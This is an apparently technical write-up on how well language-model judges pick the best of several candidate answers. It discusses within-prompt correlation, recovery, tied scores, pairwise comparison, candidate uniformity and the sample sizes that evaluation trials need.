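The audit used 5,000 prompts, each with four candidate answers, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The judge read one answer at a time and gave it a score from 0 to 100, without an explanation. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference. But picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt recovered only 21% of the gap between a random draw and the oracle.

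To see how both can be true, split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Differences between prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get good answers from almost any model and others get poor ones, and a judge's scores can reflect this even if they don't correctly rank the answers to any one prompt. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so it uses only each answer's deviation from its prompt's average. The correlation between the judge's deviations and those in the reference, called the *within-prompt correlation*, was 0.27.

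The variance shares also give a rough idea of how much each part contributes to the overall figure. Let b be the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages and w the within-prompt correlation. Then

$$r = b\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + w\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.77b + 0.22w$$

With w = 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, so the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. A judge that told prompts apart equally well but chose among answers at random would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that also tracked the differences between answers perfectly would reach only 0.63.

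A judge's overall correlation can therefore improve without its choices improving. Landesberg tried *calibration*, which rescales a judge's scores to match the reference more closely. Across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by an average of 23%, while recovery fell by 0.3 points. This is expected, because a rescaling that keeps scores in the same order also keeps the same winner.

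Adding terrible answers to the test has a similar effect. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the ordinary answers. It agreed with the reference on 98% of pairs that included an unhelpful answer and 68% of the other pairs. Someone choosing among four samples from one good model should test the judge on such samples, since few of them will be as bad as the answers Landesberg added.

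Recovery was also low (30%) on 512 maths problems with right-or-wrong labels, even though the overall correlation (0.38) was closer to the within-prompt correlation (0.30). The two correlations were closer because most of the variance in the reference was within problems.

### Stronger judges choose better

Landesberg also compared five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
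|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row. To see why, suppose that quality and score both follow a standard normal distribution within a prompt, with correlation w. Answers with score S then have average quality wS, so the top scorer has expected quality w times the expected maximum score. Quality and score have the same distribution, so the oracle's expected quality equals the expected maximum score, while a random draw has expected quality zero. Recovery is therefore w, whatever the number of candidates. This is only a rule of thumb, because real scores have ties and their errors may be worse at the top.

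It is less clear which model produced the headline figure of 21%. Landesberg calls the judge GPT-5, yet GPT-5 recovered 80% in a small test on 40 prompts. An earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), may explain the difference. It also started from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and included a deliberately unhelpful system, but GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. If the later audit reused those scores, the 21% describes how well a small, cheap model predicts GPT-5's scores. GPT-5.2's 69% could then partly reflect agreement between two closely related models. Neither possibility affects the point about prompts and answers, but the audit does not prove that GPT-5 can't choose among answers.

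### Scores that tie

In the main benchmark, the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs that answered the same prompt. It used only about 20 of the scale's 101 values.

When a judge scores two answers equally, the choice between them is random, so a judge that ties on two-thirds of mixed pairs must be right on 80% of the others to reach 60% overall. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 possible values and 40.8% with five. A scale finer than 20 values would therefore add little if the judge spread its scores across all 20, but it seems to give similar answers the same familiar number.

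Breaking ties doesn't help much unless the judge has more information to break them with. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores per answer cut this to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adding answer length to the calibration also broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but agreement with the reference about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

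Rubrics can produce fewer ties than that, but still many. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues scored eight answers to each question against a list of yes/no criteria while training small models. With one call per criterion, 26% to 38% of the pairs tied, depending on the models and the subject. With all criteria in one call, as many as 64% tied. In that worst case, all eight answers got the same score in a third of the groups, so the scores gave no basis for choosing among them.

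A tie or a narrow lead turned out to be a poor signal for deciding which difficult cases a program should send to a better judge. Landesberg supposed that a quarter of the prompts could go to the reference scorer, and compared ways of picking them. Picking the prompts with the narrowest leads captured 5% of the possible improvement over picking prompts at random. Asking the judge for a 95% range around each score and picking the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26%. The ranges were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative.

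### Asking which answer is better

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on pairs of candidates, telling the judge to declare a tie only if the two were indistinguishable. Recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. If every pair had the same gap in quality, these figures would correspond to picking the better answer 61% and 81% of the time. The separate scores evidently missed much of the difference in quality that the judge could detect.

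The gain didn't carry over reliably to four candidates. In one analysis, recovery was 51% with comparisons and 21% with scores, but the analysis relied on existing comparisons, and only 0.02% of the prompts had all six pairwise comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six for every prompt in a separate test, comparing did worse than scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from four separate scores | Recovery from six comparisons |
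|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. With so few prompts, the differences in the table could be chance. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from separate scores was 44% in the five-judge test but 26% here. Still, there is no good evidence that a full set of comparisons is worth the extra tokens with four candidates.

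Choosing from a larger set is also harder regardless of format. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), on judges of AI research agents, reports lower accuracy when the judge had to score a verified run above four to seven flawed ones than above just one. Much of such a drop comes from having more comparisons to win. A judge that wins 80% of single comparisons would beat five alternatives only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. Pairwise accuracy therefore isn't the chance of finding the best of several answers. Recovery is a fairer measure because it gives credit for picking the second best.

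The test closest to the rubric loop is a pilot on 24 prompts, each with four candidate answers from the same model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, which most people would call good, but the judge found the best answer only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Recovery was 2.2%. These results are consistent with a judge that selects no better than a random draw, but 24 prompts are far too few to establish that.

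### Candidates that are too alike

Even an excellent judge can't beat a random draw if all the candidates are equally good. Ahmed and Elafifi argue that a lack of variety is the main obstacle for small models on open-ended requests. They embed each answer, group answers with similar embeddings, and record the share in the largest group. For eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the median share over 120 prompts was 97%. All 64 answers they sampled to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed.

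Before *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the same model gave much more varied answers, with a median share of 38%. A 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model was as uniform as the smaller one, although it was tested on only 20 prompts. This suggests that the uniformity comes from the tuning, not the size of the model. However, the untuned model is also worse at the task, and some of its variety may come from incoherent answers. On another set of 40 prompts, the untuned model's share was 75%, so the size of the difference depends on the prompts.

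The untuned model's extra variety didn't make up for its weaker answers. On those 40 prompts, a single answer from the untuned model scored 5.5 out of 10. Returning the most central answer of the largest group raised this to 6.2, still well below the 7.8 for a single answer from the tuned model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the untuned model, which didn't get the chat format that the tuned one did. Raising the temperature also lowered quality by more than selection recovered. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered scores by 0.81 points per answer, and selecting the central answer recovered 0.17, which is within noise, leaving a net loss of 0.64 points.

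The model was also shown all its own answers and asked to choose the one most consistent with the others. On open-ended prompts, this gained 0.33 points with 8 candidates, 0.21 with 16 and nothing measurable with 64. On 50 maths problems it never helped, and with 16 candidates it did 12 points worse than taking the first answer. The interval around that loss is wide (2 to 24 points), but the loss is at least a reason not to assume that self-selection is harmless.

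The answers may still have differed in quality. All of these methods select the most typical answer, whereas a rubric is meant to identify the best one. Ahmed and Elafifi scored only the answers that some method picked, so nobody knows how much better the best of the 64 was. Two answers can also have nearly the same embedding even when one contains a serious mistake. For example, a recipe with a teaspoon of salt would probably be grouped with the same recipe with a cup of salt.

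Similarity measures also need a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports heavy repetition on open-ended queries across more than 70 models, within one model's answers and between models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that most of those measurements had no baseline, such as the similarity of people's answers to the same queries. Any two answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike compared with unrelated texts. For selection, the gap in quality between the oracle and a random draw is a better measure of variety than any similarity score.

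### A judge's accuracy and its usefulness

Zhang and colleagues had two fairly weak generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer 200 science and 200 medical questions. Single answers averaged between 26 and 55 points out of 100, depending on the model and subject. Two judges then each picked the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40 candidate answers, and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the picks. The picks outscored single answers in all 32 combinations of generator, subject, judge and number of candidates, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40.

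Unlike a model judging its own answers, these judges were given the dataset's rubric for each question, and the final grader used the same rubric. The rubrics, from the collection by Gunjal and colleagues, drew on reference answers. The experiment therefore shows that a judge with the right criteria can find better answers, and that even small models' answers differ enough to be worth choosing among when the criteria require specific facts. It doesn't test whether a model can come up with those criteria.

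Zhang and colleagues mainly asked whether a judge that gives better verdicts is also more useful. To measure the verdicts, they compared each judge's decisions on individual criteria, for a fixed set of answers, with the combined verdict of three stronger models. They also checked whether each judge repeated its decisions and whether its explanations supported them. To measure usefulness, they trained small models with the judge's scores as the reward and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

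The two didn't always go together. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing yes/no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 lowered accuracy in all four settings, yet the models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is ties. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in every setting, and answers that tie give training nothing to learn from. (The accuracy comparison is a loose one, because a rating that was nearly right got partial credit.)

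This mismatch concerns training, and Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for best-of-n, where the judges gave each answer one overall score. But selection also depends entirely on differences among answers to the same request, so a slightly less accurate judge that separates the candidates could well choose better than a more accurate one that scores them the same. Accuracy on individual criteria is useful, but it can't replace measuring the answers the judge selects.

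### What a small trial can show

Suppose a developer runs such a measurement on 50 requests with known answers, two candidates each, and finds that the verifier does no better than a random draw. If the generator is right 60% of the time on every request, only about 24 of the 50 pairs have one right and one wrong candidate, and the other 26 provide no information about the verifier.

How many mixed pairs would be enough? The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number needed to tell one proportion from another. For a verifier that picks the right answer 60% of the time instead of 50%, it is

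$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A small correction that NIST also describes raises the number of mixed pairs needed from 194 to 204. At 24 mixed pairs for every 50 prompts, getting 194 takes about 400 prompts. If the requests vary in difficulty, fewer pairs are mixed, so the trial needs more prompts. The last column below uses the earlier example of easy and hard requests, where 30% of pairs are mixed.

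| Verifier's accuracy on mixed pairs | Mixed pairs needed | Prompts if 48% are mixed | Prompts if 30% are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,631 | 2,610 |
| 60% | 194 | 404 | 647 |
| 70% | 47 | 98 | 157 |
| 80% | 20 | 42 | 67 |

Fifty prompts are therefore enough to detect a very good verifier but not a modest one. With 24 mixed pairs, the verifier would have to get 18 right for the result to be significant, and one with a true accuracy of 60% does that only about one time in ten. If it gets exactly 12 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, so a finding of "no better than random" may mean only that there were too few prompts.

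The same problem arises for open-ended requests with graded quality. With about 500 labelled prompts, Landesberg's estimate of recovery had a 95% interval of 17% to 29%. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 50 prompts would give roughly ±19 points and 24 prompts ±27. The pilot's 2.2% is therefore compatible with both the main benchmark's 21% and a judge that makes things worse.

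### Getting more out of the same prompts

A small trial can avoid some noise by calculating the random baseline instead of drawing candidates at random. If three of four candidates are right, a random draw succeeds 75% of the time on that prompt, and averaging these figures over all prompts gives the exact baseline for the sampled candidates. Drawing one candidate at random from each of the 50 pairs would add an error with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the gain from a verifier with 60% accuracy.

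All methods should choose from the same candidates and be compared prompt by prompt. Otherwise, a method can look better just because it got easier prompts or better samples. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence, so Landesberg calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, treating the benchmark as 5,000 observations, not 20,000.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) handles ties sensibly by recording the worst, average and best outcomes. If three of ten candidates share the top score and two of those three are right, these are 0, 2/3 and 1. The average is the expected result of random tie-breaking, and a wide range means that much of the selection depended on chance. The same benchmark measures gains against the model's low-temperature answer instead of a random draw, which is a stricter test and worth adding where that answer is available.

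An audit should report the number of mixed prompts alongside its result. When quality is graded on a scale, the equivalent figure is the gap between the oracle and the random draw. A noisy reference inflates this gap, because the answer with the best reference score got that score partly by luck. Landesberg and Narayan's GPT-5 reference scored each answer only once, at a temperature that made its scores vary. Scoring every answer twice avoids the problem, because the first set of scores can be used to pick the best candidate and the second to measure how good it is. If the gap measured this way is small, the candidates were too alike for any verifier to help much. If it is large and recovery is near zero over several hundred prompts, the verifier is at fault.
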